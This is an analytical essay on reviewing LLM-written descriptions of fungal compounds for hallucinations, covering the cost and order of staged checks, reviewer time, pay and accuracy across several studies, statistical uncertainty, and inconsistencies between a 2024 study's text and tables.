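These pass rates are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. The 88% for single sentences, for example, would be much lower if one unverified sentence were enough to fail a whole text. The 49 unverified sentences came from 20 texts, an average of about two and a half per text, so most of the texts would probably have failed unless the unverified sentences were concentrated in a few of them.

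When reviewing compound descriptions, marking each claim as supported, contradicted, not found or impossible to assess would preserve most of the useful information. If the text has citations, the reviewer can record in a separate column whether each one supports its claim. The reviewer can still give the whole output a single yes or no at the end, as the 2024 protocol requires. A later reader could apply a different rule for deciding that yes or no without searching the literature again.

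### True but uninformative descriptions

At the specificity check (STEP 3), the experts rejected 9 of the 94 factual definitions in Task 1 and 18 of the 154 factual descriptions in Task 2 as too general for the prompt. BioGPT produced 14 of these 27 failures. Besides ergosterol, it described alternariol as having a wide range of biological activities and flavasperone as having a wide range of pharmacological properties. These sentences would still be acceptable if the compound's name were replaced with another, so a chemist learns almost nothing about the compound from them.

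Longer prompts led BioGPT to give more factual definitions, but most of the improvement came from safe generalities. When the prompt was only the compound's name, or the name followed by "is", BioGPT gave one factual definition in 20, and it was not specific. When the team added "a compound" or "a substance", the number rose to seven, of which two were specific. Judged by the factuality check alone, the extra words could seem to have brought out more hidden knowledge than they did.

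Vague sentences also make the factuality check less reliable. The reviewers accepted "a wide range of biological activities" but rejected BioGPT's claims that verrucarin A and fumitremorgin C have a unique structure and way of working, although they described all of these as general statements that the model repeated. The verdicts may differ because "unique" is a strong claim, which a single similar compound would disprove, while nobody has defined how many activities make a wide range. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about either phrase.

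The required level of detail depends on the question. A genus may be enough to support "is isolated from fungi", but someone who wants to order a culture needs the species. GPT-4 sometimes gave only *Myrothecium* as the source of verrucarin A, but none of its 48 factual descriptions failed the specificity check. Either the genus-only answers had already failed on other details, or the reviewers thought a genus was specific enough. The instructions should state how specific an answer must be.

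Hu and colleagues had a more systematic way to recognise an answer that was too general. In another part of their study, they asked GPT-4 to name the function shared by each group of genes from the Gene Ontology, which arranges biological functions from broad to narrow. One group's official name was "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process", meaning that the genes slow the breakdown of a type of fat. GPT-4's answer, "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking", was related but much broader.

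About 60% of GPT-4's names were close to the official ones, as measured by a program that compares meanings. The study's headline figure of 73% also includes names that matched a broader category. A specificity check would remove roughly that difference of 13 percentage points. A reviewer could similarly use the ChEBI hierarchy to check whether a model has given a compound's narrow chemical class or only a broader one.

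Longer texts are less likely to pass the description check. They are more likely to pass the specificity check, because each additional claim is another chance to include a specific fact. ChatGPT's longer definitions include general remarks, such as that aphidicolin needs further research, but only one of its 23 factual definitions failed on specificity. The protocol has no rule for texts that mix specific claims with filler. Reviewers could require at least one supported claim that answers the prompt at the right level and ignore the filler, since readers can skip filler more easily than they can correct a false claim.

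## What staged review costs and how the order of checks matters

Wysocka and colleagues report that the first screen reduced the number of outputs needing an expert by 33% in Task 1 and 46% in Task 2. They describe this in their conclusion as a reduction in experts' effort, but they counted outputs and did not measure review time. The percentages would apply to effort only if the rejected outputs would have taken an expert as long to check as the rest.

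The figures may overstate how much time the screen saves, because an expert needs only seconds to reject an output like GPT-2's line about the protagonists of a series, even without a screen. But they also leave out the time saved by stopping review early. In Task 2, review stopped when the fungus was wrong, so only 21% of the outputs reached the description check, which is probably the slowest. Weighing these effects requires an estimate of how long each check takes.

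### The expected cost of one output

Engineers have studied the same problem since the 1950s for machines that work only if every part works. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a missile radar set that stands idle except during alerts and needs regular checkups. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) considers a manufactured item that must pass every test at final inspection. In both cases testing stops at the first failure, as it does in the 2024 protocol.

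Let *c1*, *c2* and *c3* be the costs of the checks in the order in which reviewers make them, and *p1*, *p2* and *p3* their pass rates. Every output gets the first check. Only a share *p1* gets the second, and only a share *p1* × *p2* gets the third. The expected cost per output is therefore:

*E* = *c1* + *p1* × *c2* + *p1* × *p2* × *c3*

Each further check adds its own cost multiplied by the pass rates of all earlier checks. The last check's pass rate does not affect the total cost because no check follows it. Costs can be measured in minutes or money, and money is the better unit if a non-expert does the screening for lower pay.

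### Which check should come first

Running the quickest check first doesn't always take the least time overall. Suppose check A takes 2 minutes and passes 90% of outputs, while check B takes 5 minutes and passes 50%. Starting with A takes an average of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 minutes per output, because A rejects so few outputs that B nearly always has to follow. Starting with B takes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 minutes.

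The correct rule is to sort the checks by *c*/(1 − *p*), lowest first, where *c* is the time a check takes and *p* is the probability that an output passes it. This ratio is the average time needed to find one failure. Check A takes 2/0.1 = 20 minutes per rejected output and check B takes 5/0.5 = 10, so B goes first. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) reports that three researchers working in different contexts found the rule independently between 1960 and 1969.

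Swapping two neighbouring checks, *a* and *b*, shows why it holds. Let *Q* be the share of outputs that reach this pair. With *a* first, the pair costs *Q*(*ca* + *pa* × *cb*) per output. With *b* first, it costs *Q*(*cb* + *pb* × *ca*). The swap does not affect the checks before the pair, and it does not affect the later ones either, since a share *Q* × *pa* × *pb* goes on to them in both cases. Putting *a* first is therefore at least as cheap if:

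*ca* + *pa* × *cb* ≤ *cb* + *pb* × *ca*

Collecting the terms gives *ca*(1 − *pb*) ≤ *cb*(1 − *pa*), and dividing by both failure rates gives *ca*/(1 − *pa*) ≤ *cb*/(1 − *pb*). If two neighbouring checks are out of this order, swapping them lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged. Repeating this until no such pair is left sorts the whole sequence by *c*/(1 − *p*), from lowest to highest.

The proof requires the checks to be independent, meaning that an output's result on one check does not change its chance of passing another. Generated text doesn't meet this condition well, because an output that is off topic is also unlikely to name the right fungus. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this research, Ünlüyurt (2025) reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every long list of tests.

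A protocol with four checks has only 24 possible orders, so a laboratory could calculate the cost of each. Getting the data is harder, because a staged review never shows how an output that failed one check would have done on the next. The laboratory would first have to run every check on every output in a small random sample.

### When one check has to precede another

Ünlüyurt describes precedence constraints, which apply when one test must come before another for logical, physical or technological reasons. In drug development, for instance, animal tests come before human tests.

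When a claim states a relation between two entities, an expert has to identify the entities before checking the relation. For example, an expert checking whether a fungus makes a compound must first establish which fungus the name refers to, because otherwise they would not know what to search for. This order is a logical requirement, so it holds even if identifying the fungus takes an hour and the search takes one minute.

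Constraints also complicate the sorting rule, as an example from Rostami and colleagues illustrates. In their example, test 4 may not start until test 1 is complete:

| Test | Cost | Pass rate | Cost per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 90% | 400 |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |

Doing the tests in numerical order costs 30.605 on average. Always choosing the permitted test with the lowest cost per failure found gives the order 2, 1, 4, 3 and an average cost of 12.75. The best order is 1, 4, 2, 3, which costs 8.42. Test 1 has a high cost per failure found on its own, but doing it first permits test 4. Together the two cost 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 on average and reject 91% of items, or about 6.5 per failure found, which is lower than for test 2.

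Looking up a fungus in a register is a similar case. Most of the names that models generate are real, so the lookup alone rejects few outputs and its ratio may be poor. But it has to come before the comparison with the documented producers, which rejects many. A laboratory should therefore assess the two steps together, and the protocol combines them in STEP 2A.

The order of STEP 2A and STEP 2B is less strict, because an expert can check claims about the compound without knowing the fungus. Whether the fungus should still be checked first depends on the costs.

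### Task 2 with assumed times

Nobody has timed the protocol, so this example assumes that the first screen takes 1 minute per output, the entity check 5 minutes and the description check 20 minutes. It uses the study's pass counts and leaves out the specificity check for now.

| Procedure | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks on every output | 1,210 × (1 + 5 + 20) | 524 |
| First screen, then both expert checks on whatever passes | 1,210 × 1 + 650 × (5 + 20) | 291 |
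| No screen, but stopping at a wrong entity | 1,210 × 5 + 249 × 20 | 184 |
| All three stages | 1,210 × 1 + 650 × 5 + 249 × 20 | 157 |

The full staged review takes 7.8 minutes per output instead of 26. Stopping at wrong entities saves more time than the screen does. Adding the stopping rule to a review that already has a screen saves 134 hours, while adding the screen to a review that already stops at wrong entities saves 27.

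The 184-hour figure assumes that every output that failed the screen would also have failed the entity check. This is probably true of most of them, but a repetitive or badly written text can still name the right fungus. The description check would add 20 minutes for each such text. If one in ten of the 560 rejected outputs named the right fungus, the total would rise to about 202 hours, and the screen would save 45 hours instead of 27.

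Other assumed times would change the totals, but the ranking is fairly robust. With a one-minute screen and a five-minute entity check, stopping at wrong entities saves more time than the screen does as long as the description check takes over four minutes. With a 20-minute description check, the ranking would reverse if the entity check took more than about 16 minutes. That could happen with obscure compounds, because an expert can accept a fungus after finding one good paper but has to search much longer before rejecting it.

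Experts would need 504 hours to run both of their checks on all 1,210 outputs. The screen alone would cut this to 271 hours, the reported 46% reduction. If review also stopped for any output found to have wrong entities, experts would need 137 hours, a 73% reduction.

However, a sensible expert would not spend 25 minutes checking text that makes no sense. A fairer comparison is with an expert who works through all the stages alone and stops at the first failure, which takes the full 157 hours. Handing the screening to a non-expert saves that expert 20 hours, or 13%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the order of the checks and the stopping rule rather than from recruiting a non-expert. On these assumptions, the study's two experts, who each did every stage, would have spent about 315 hours in total, excluding their discussions.

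### Cheaper orders within the protocol

The sorting rule supports most of the 2024 order. With the assumed times, the first screen takes 2.2 minutes of reviewing time per rejected output, the entity check takes 8.1 and the description check takes 52.

The specificity check, though, seems to come too late. If it takes one minute per output, rejecting 18 of 154 outputs takes 8.6 minutes per rejection, far less than the description check takes. It doesn't logically have to come last, since a reader can see that "a wide range of biological activities" is vague without knowing whether it is true.

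Moving it ahead of the description check would add 95 one-minute checks but spare the expert at least 18 long ones, saving more than four hours overall. However, texts that are both vague and false would no longer count as hallucinations, so a laboratory that wants to compare its counts with those in the 2024 study should keep the original order.

Task 1 has no separate entity check, but an expert can still start with the claims that are quickest to check and most likely to be wrong. Wysocka and colleagues found that BioGPT-large had assigned the wrong producer in 28% of its non-factual definitions. Checking the producer first adds no work, since the expert has to check it at some point anyway, and under all-or-nothing scoring the expert can stop if it is wrong. For ChatGPT's Task 2 descriptions, the year and the discoverer's name would be good places to start because they were often wrong.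 The order saves no work under claim-by-claim scoring, because the expert has to check every claim.

Grouping the outputs by compound could save more work than any change in the order of checks. Ünlüyurt describes a version of the problem in which testers run several tests as a batch, with one fixed cost for the batch and a further cost for each test. Looking up producers is similar, because all 121 Task 2 outputs for verrucarin A concern the same relation. An expert can compile the list of the compound's producers once and compare each output with it.

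If compiling a list took 30 minutes and each comparison took one minute, the entity checks for all ten compounds would take 16 hours instead of 54. A one-minute screen would then add more working time than it saved, because it would take as long as the comparison it was meant to prevent.

A deadline can also justify departing from the order that takes the least work. Agnetis and colleagues proved that, when several people can test at once, the only reason to run tests simultaneously is to finish on time. If the expert started the entity checks without waiting for the screening, the Task 2 review would take 204 hours of work instead of 157, though it might finish sooner.

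### Savings for individual models

The totals for Task 2 combine results from models that failed at very different stages. The table applies the same assumed times to the 110 outputs from each of six models. Doing every check on every output would take 2,860 minutes per model.

| Model | Screen, but no stopping at a wrong entity | No screen, but stopping at a wrong entity | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
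| GPT-2 | 110 | 550 | 110 |
| Bloom | 435 | 610 | 235 |
| GPT-3 | 1,535 | 1,070 | 915 |
| BioGPT-large | 2,210 | 1,430 | 1,410 |
| GPT-4 | 2,285 | 1,670 | 1,665 |
| ChatGPT | 2,685 | 1,530 | 1,605 |

The screen rejects every GPT-2 output. For GPT-4 it saves five minutes in nearly 28 hours of review. For ChatGPT it adds 75 minutes, because a reviewer reads 110 texts to remove seven. Checking the entity first would reduce the time from 1,605 minutes to 1,579, even if someone still screened the 49 outputs that passed.

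If outputs that fail the screen would also fail the entity check, the screen saves time only when the screening time per rejected output is less than the 5 minutes an entity check takes. That screening time is 4.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 15.7 minutes for ChatGPT. Even for GPT-4, this comparison overstates the screen's benefit, because 15 of GPT-4's outputs asked for more context or called the question incomplete, and an expert can see immediately that such an answer names no fungus.

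Screening ChatGPT's outputs takes a non-expert 110 minutes and saves the expert 35, so it saves money only if the expert is paid more than about three times as much per hour. The ratio would have to be higher for a newer model that almost always writes readable and relevant text. If only 2% of outputs failed, the screener would spend 50 minutes for each rejection. For such models, it makes more sense to skip the screening and have the expert reject the occasional bad text during the entity check.

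### Measured times per claim

Four studies report how long people took to check claims, and the times differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, checked short answers to factual questions in four European languages. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had annotators check answers about misleading information from Japanese social media. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, had clinical experts check medical claims from Reddit. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had specialists check long AI-written research reports.

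| Study | Item | Evidence | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | Part of a short answer | A Wikipedia page supplied with the question | About 10 seconds |
| Niwa and colleagues | One claim | Up to ten web pages, found in advance | 3 minutes |
| Joseph and colleagues | One medical claim | Ten abstracts, found in advance | About 20 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues (*DeepFact*) | One sentence from a research report | The wider literature | At least 25 minutes over four rounds |

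The ten-second figure comes from a rate of roughly 350 claims an hour. A program split the answers at punctuation marks and common words such as "the", so many of these claims are only sentence fragments. The answers averaged about 25 tokens, and those in the final collection contained just over four claims each. A reviewer who has read the question and the Wikipedia page can judge all four almost at once. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast an expert could check four separate facts about an obscure compound.

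Niwa and colleagues' annotators had more to read and record. For each claim, they read the question and the full answer, then went through the candidate pages in order until they could decide. They labeled the claim's factuality and importance, and when they found evidence, they copied the link and the relevant passage. The team had excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time. The 5,856 annotations took 294 hours. Three people judged every claim, so each claim took nine minutes in total.

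Joseph and colleagues' experts didn't have to search for evidence either, but they had a lot to record. They rated each of the ten abstracts for relevance in four respects. If an abstract was relevant, they also marked the key passage and recorded whether it supported the claim. They then sorted the abstracts into tiers, gave an overall verdict and wrote an explanation of about 100 words. Documenting the judgement therefore took much of the 20 minutes, and an expert who only had to answer yes or no could probably have finished sooner.

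In the *DeepFact* study, the experts also had to find the evidence. Checking 944 claims took over 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim. A single difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was spread over several technical papers. Small differences in specialism also slowed the experts. In a pilot, an annotator who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more errors on a report about document retrieval systems, although both subjects belong to language model research. Concentration also declined over long sessions.

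The time experts spent on review fell sharply from round to round. They worked alone in the first round. In the next three, they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents and looked again only at disputed claims. Of the 621 claims in the main test set, 361 needed work in the second round, 247 in the third and 182 in the fourth. The first round took 65.5% of the experts' time and the last took 5.7%. They spent less than a third as long on each claim in the last round as in the first. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in time to fewer conflicts and to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports and the evidence.

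These studies suggest that one minute is ample for screening a short text. Five minutes for the entity check is plausible if the expert already has a list of producers, but optimistic if each output requires a new search. The description check could easily take more than 20 minutes. At Hu and colleagues' limit of about ten minutes per search, a description with three hard-to-find claims could take half an hour. The longer the description check takes, the more time the expert would save by stopping when the entity is wrong.

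Some claims need no search. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators first decided whether a claim was scientifically worth checking, and looked for support only if it was. Whether this step saves time depends on how often it removes a claim. Niwa and colleagues found that 9% of their claims were impossible to evaluate, such as opinions and remarks by a model about its own abilities. At that rate, if screening takes ten seconds per claim, annotators spend just under two minutes screening for each claim they remove. Each removal then saves about one minute overall if the full check takes three minutes, and about 18 if it takes 20.

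### What the reviewers cost

Hourly pay varies much less than review time. Joseph and colleagues paid their clinical experts $22 to $35 an hour, and the doctoral students who served as specialists for *DeepFact* received about $30 on average. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) cites $25 an hour for annotators from a professional vendor who marked false passages in an earlier collection of answers. It estimates the cost of labelling the question-answering part at roughly $3,000, which would pay for about 120 hours at that rate.

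The cost per claim depends mainly on how long each review takes and how many reviewers check the claim. Niwa and colleagues' contract cost $2.50 per annotation, or $7.50 per claim. Joseph and colleagues spent $1,432.20 on 100 reviews, or about $14 each, but five experts reviewed every claim, so each claim cost about $72. At $30 an hour, the 25-minute minimum in *DeepFact* comes to about $13.

At the same rate, the 137 expert hours in the Task 2 example would cost about $4,100, compared with $15,100 for both expert checks on every output. Reviewers with doctorates in microbiology or pharmacology may well charge more, and a laboratory also has to find them. Joseph and colleagues received 117 proposals over four weeks, tested 19 candidates, interviewed seven and recruited five. Those five experts then spent four hours in meetings about disagreements and guidelines.

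The calculation changes again if curators correct the outputs. Sampath Kumar and colleagues allow for rework, in which a factory repairs a failed item and tests it again. Similarly, a curator may change "Ergoderma lucidum" to "Ganoderma lucidum" and continue the review. The entity check then saves less time, because a failure no longer ends the review. The order of checks should therefore depend on how often each one ends the review rather than how often it finds a fault.

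These calculations assume the checks make no mistakes. Under the cost formula, a careless screener who threw out half the good outputs would appear to have saved a lot of expert time. Ünlüyurt describes ways to correct for this, such as adding a penalty for each wrong verdict or limiting how often the procedure may be wrong. Both require an estimate of how often the reviewers err.

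## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

In *DeepFact*, a study of long AI-written research reports, Huang and colleagues measured how often reviewers err by hiding claims with known verdicts among those that specialists were checking. Working without software help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these seeded claims correctly.

### How the specialists did alone

The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, and each had published in their field as first author. Each specialist wrote six research questions in their field, and three AI systems wrote reports answering them. The specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The team drew about 40 claims from each chosen report, favouring those that were central to its argument or that a program had flagged as doubtful.

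The researchers made each false seeded claim by altering a sentence from a report and confirming that the change introduced an error. They made each true one by choosing a narrow statement with a citation and checking that the citation supported it. The test set of 621 claims contained 120 false seeded claims and 23 true ones, a ratio slightly higher than the planned four to one. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

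The specialists judged 87 of the 143 seeded claims (61%) correctly, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts. Someone who called every seeded claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%. But the specialists didn't know that most of these claims were false, and most of the ordinary claims around them were true.

The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 planted false claims, depending on how they judged the 23 true ones. They caught 64 false claims if they accepted every true claim, and 87 if they rejected every true claim.

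The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of claims. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims that reviewers reject, and *t* the share of true claims that they accept:

accuracy = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *t*

Suppose the specialists caught 69 of the false claims (*s* = 0.575) and accepted 18 of the true ones (*t* = 0.78), which gives the observed 87 correct judgments. Of the 501 unaltered test claims, 27% were unsupported. On that mix, the same reviewers would score about 73%, so the 60.8% does not estimate how often specialists are right about ordinary claims.

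### What changed when they audited software

In three further rounds, the specialists saw the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong software checkers. They could keep or change their verdicts, and they knew that both they and the software made mistakes. Their accuracy on the seeded claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, and finally 90.9%.

Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of who corrected or misled whom. They don't say which round it covers, but the totals fit only the first audit. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

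| Specialist at first | Software | Specialist after the audit | Seeded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

The software judged 104 claims correctly. The specialists judged 87 correctly on their own and 115 after the audit. They switched to the software's answer in 32 of the 40 cases where only the software was right, and in 4 of the 23 where only they had been right.

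Both reviewers initially misjudged 16 claims, and none of these errors were corrected. The procedure is weak here because a claim gets a second look only when the reviewers disagree.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software, because no specialists rechecked the claims without it and rereading alone may have helped. Specialists would also have scored better just by becoming more suspicious, since 84% of the seeded claims were false. The final result is still good. The specialists made only 13 mistakes in total, so they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims.

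### Errors in reports and errors in short descriptions

Some of the seeded errors resemble those in the compound study. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped two cited papers so that each got credit for the other's finding, which is the same kind of error as crediting a compound to the wrong discoverer. In another, they changed the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, an error much like the wrong number of carbon atoms in ChatGPT's formula for aphidicolin.

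Other kinds of seeded error rarely occur in a short definition. One original sentence listed persistence among several factors linked to language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor. The researchers' list of error types also includes blending results from different studies and leaving out contrary evidence, both of which usually require a longer text.

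Checking a report is also harder because it can contain hundreds of claims, and the evidence for one of them may be spread over several papers, whereas a single paper may be enough to settle whether a fungus makes a compound. The researchers also designed their changes to be plausible, while a microbiologist would easily spot that a name like "Streptomyces myriocin" is wrong. Experts reviewing compounds should therefore do better than 60.8%, at least at the entity check. But they may still miss small details. Both experts in the 2024 study passed ChatGPT's definition of myriocin even though it contained the wrong year.

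### What early stopping hides

The published number of faulty descriptions is a minimum, because reviewers don't count an output's other errors once it names the wrong fungus. In Task 2, 95 of the 249 outputs with the correct fungus (38%) failed the description check. If the 303 outputs with the wrong fungus had failed at the same rate, they would have added 116 faulty descriptions. They could well have had more, since a model that names the wrong fungus for a compound is probably less accurate about that compound in general.

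The scoring also leaves out some correct material. Wysocka and colleagues say the scores understate how factual the models' texts were overall, especially GPT-4's, because outputs without the requested relation did not count. They call such outputs "not specific", but under their flow chart an output that doesn't mention a fungus fails the entity check and never reaches the specificity check.

The early checks also change which compounds the later ones cover. Of GPT-4's 56 answers with a correct fungus, 44 were about four compounds: fumitremorgin C, alternariol, verrucarin A and myriocin. Of ChatGPT's 49, 33 were about the first three. GPT-4's 86% pass rate at the description check therefore mostly measures how well it describes compounds it can already match to a correct fungus, and is a poor guide to how well it would describe an obscure one.

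### How false rejections add up

A good output has to pass every check, so each check is another chance to lose it. If *k* checks each wrongly reject a share *a* of the good outputs that reach them, and their mistakes are independent, the total loss is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

Task 2 has four checks. If each wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs that reach it, about 81% (0.95⁴) pass all four and the review loses about 19%. The total loss is about 4% if each check wrongly rejects 1%, and 34% if each rejects 10%. To keep the total loss to 5%, each check could wrongly reject no more than about 1.3%.

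In the study, 136 Task 2 outputs passed every check. If all of them were good and each check had wrongly rejected 5% of the good outputs it received, reviewers would have started with about 167 good outputs and rejected 31 of them. Nobody has measured the actual rate of wrongful rejection. The loss would be smaller if the same awkwardly written outputs tended to fail several checks, because reviewers can reject each output only once.

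Each of the four checks looks for a different fault, so usually only one can catch a given error. Together they therefore protect less against false acceptances than four checks for the same fault would. For example, only the description check can catch a wrong year of discovery. If the expert overlooks it there, the error stays in, however careful the reviewers are at the first screen, the entity check and the specificity check.

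### Omissions and facts without a source

The protocol does not require descriptions to be complete. BioGPT described aphidicolin as a compound that inhibits DNA replication by inhibiting the enzyme DNA polymerase alpha. ChatGPT's accepted definitions add that toxicity has limited its clinical use. Both models' definitions passed, but BioGPT's omits the toxicity, which a chemist considering aphidicolin as a drug would need to know about.

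The entity check also fails to catch incomplete lists of producers. The dataset has eight fungi for ergosterol, but BioGPT-large's correct answers repeatedly named the same one, *Ganoderma lucidum*. Each of these answers passes the check, but someone using the model to survey ergosterol producers would miss most of them.

All-or-nothing scoring makes this worse because a single wrong fact fails the whole description, while omissions aren't penalized. Reviewers could counter this by listing the required facts before reading any outputs. For an antibiotic, the list might be its chemical class, known producers, targets and any important toxicity. They could then report how many of these facts each description contains, separately from whether the description is true.

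A true statement can also fail a check because nobody has published the evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, which checks claims against existing papers and cannot run experiments. Even for ordinary questions, Niwa and colleagues could neither support nor refute 29% of their claims from the web pages they had collected, although they had at least one page for all but two claims.

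Researchers are unlikely ever to test some medical questions in a trial, because the trial would be unethical, impractical or of little use to medicine. In the last round of their study, Joseph and colleagues asked five clinical experts to judge five health claims using ten trial abstracts per claim, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". One claim was about grapefruit and epilepsy drugs, a combination no trial had tested.

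### How much ten compounds can show

With its best prompt, GPT-4 defined 8 of the 10 compounds correctly, and ChatGPT defined 7. A 95% interval gives a sense of how much such a score could owe to the choice of compounds. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a small sample, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

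Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of compounds and *z* = 1.96. The interval runs from about 49% to 94% for 8 out of 10 and from about 40% to 89% for 7 out of 10, so the two overlap almost completely.

Comparing the models compound by compound doesn't help either. Only compounds that one model defined correctly and the other did not can show a difference between them. With scores of 8 and 7, there are at most five such compounds, split three to two, which could easily happen by chance. A laboratory would need roughly 290 compounds per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70% accuracy, if each model got different compounds. It would usually need fewer if it tested both models on the same ones.

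Each score also comes from the best of four prompts, and picking the best result after the fact tends to overstate a model's performance. Over all four prompts, GPT-4 gave 28 factual definitions out of 40 and ChatGPT gave 23.

The 110 answers each model gave in Task 2 measure accuracy less precisely than 110 independent answers would, because they cover only ten compounds, with eleven answers about each. A model that is right about a compound in one wording tends to be right in the others. GPT-4 named a correct fungus in all eleven answers for four compounds, in none for ergosterol, and in 12 of 55 for the other five.

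If all 110 answers were independent, GPT-4's rate of 51% would have an interval from 42% to 60%. The interval is much wider if each compound counts as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the ten compounds' shares of correct answers, divided by √10. It is at least 0.135, against 0.048 if the answers were independent, so the 110 answers carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. The interval runs from about 20% to 82% at its narrowest.

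Huang and colleagues faced the same problem, because claims in one report tend to be right or wrong together. They drew 15 reports at random from their 15 test reports, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two rounds of review. They repeated this 20,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. The last audit round improved on the one before by 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9. Niwa and colleagues likewise resampled whole questions instead of single claims.

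### Whether reviewers agree

Wysocka and colleagues do not report reviewer agreement in the 2024 study. In their 2023 preprint, reviewers disagreed on 22 of 1,690 outputs (1.3%), a very low rate.

Many of those outputs were easy to judge, though. Two people will rarely disagree about whether incoherent text from GPT-2 defines a compound. The rate of disagreement on outputs whose facts the experts had to look up would be more informative, but it can't be worked out from a single total. Reviewers who had not helped design the study might also agree less often.

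At the other extreme, the five clinical experts in the study by Joseph and colleagues agreed little better than chance on the overall verdict (kappa = 0.124), even though they had the same claims and abstracts and had already discussed their disagreements in earlier rounds.

That kappa value makes the experts look more divided than they were. All five gave the same verdict, "no relevant abstracts", on three of the five claims. When one label is this common, chance agreement is high, so a few differences are enough to bring kappa close to zero. Five claims are also too few for a stable estimate.

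The discussions showed, however, that experts who read a claim the same way could still disagree about how serious its error was. If a patient expects pineapple juice to relieve sinus problems within days, one expert may see a small exaggeration and another a harmful falsehood. Reviewers who try to separate major from minor hallucinations in compound descriptions are likely to face the same difficulty.

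Reviewers agree much more often when they judge a claim from the same passage. Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 claims using the passage that supported each original verdict. All three labels matched for 94% of the claims. This is good evidence that the passages justify the verdicts, but it doesn't show that a new reviewer would have found the same passages.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. In *DeepFact*, specialists who rechecked ordinary claims about a month after the audits repeated their earlier verdicts 92.7% of the time. That figure would include any verdicts that were wrong both times because a specialist misread a paper in the same way twice.

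### Where the 2024 study's text and tables differ

Several results in the 2024 study have one value in the text and another in the tables or in the counts that follow from them:

| Result | In the text | From the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Fungi that GPT-4 named in Task 2 | Only true producers | 56 of 77 correct |
| GPT-4's hallucinations in Task 2 | 56% in one place, 54.4% in another | 39 of 110 (35%) |
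| Compounds the best model defined correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BioGPT answers that named a fungus | 62 | 57 |
| BioGPT's correct *Aspergillus* answers | 11 | 13 |
| BioGPT-large's correct answers on ergosterol | 8 of 10 prompts | 7 of 11 prompts |

The claim about GPT-4's fungi is the most likely to mislead, because a laboratory that believed it might skip the entity check for GPT-4. The differences over BioGPT are small and don't affect any conclusion. For example, the figure of 62 for BioGPT is the number of outputs that passed the first screen, so someone probably copied it from the wrong column.

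GPT-4 still leads in the tables on both tasks, so the study's overall ranking doesn't depend on these discrepancies, but they are a reason to quote the tables rather than the text. A public file with every output and its verdict at each check would let readers recalculate all of these figures.

### How to find the missing errors

The most direct remedy for early stopping is to audit a random sample of rejected outputs. For example, someone could mix 60 randomly chosen outputs from the 560 that failed the first screen in Task 2 with outputs that passed, so that the expert cannot tell which are which. If the expert finds no good output among the 60, the share of good outputs among all 560 is probably below 5%, though that still allows for up to 28 of them.

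Reviewers could check a separate sample of the outputs with a wrong fungus to find their other errors. Each output would need the full description check, so a sample of 60 would take about 20 hours at the 20 minutes per output assumed earlier, a substantial addition to a 157-hour review. A laboratory needs this sample to learn what kinds of error a model makes, but not to filter outputs.

Seeded claims measure how many errors reviewers miss. They are easy to make for compound descriptions, since a colleague can change *Aspergillus fumigatus* to *Aspergillus terreus*, move a discovery by ten years or replace "inhibits" with "activates". The set also needs unaltered descriptions that an expert has verified, preferably including some of compounds with little-known producers, to measure how often reviewers reject true claims. Huang and colleagues had only 23 true seeded claims, too few to measure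 the false rejection rate well.

Reviewers should see the seeded claims afterwards, in case the answer key is wrong. The specialists in *DeepFact* confirmed 99.3% of their seeded claims. The results apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and they are imprecise unless the set of planted errors is large. If a reviewer catches 32 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true detection rate is about 65% to 90%.

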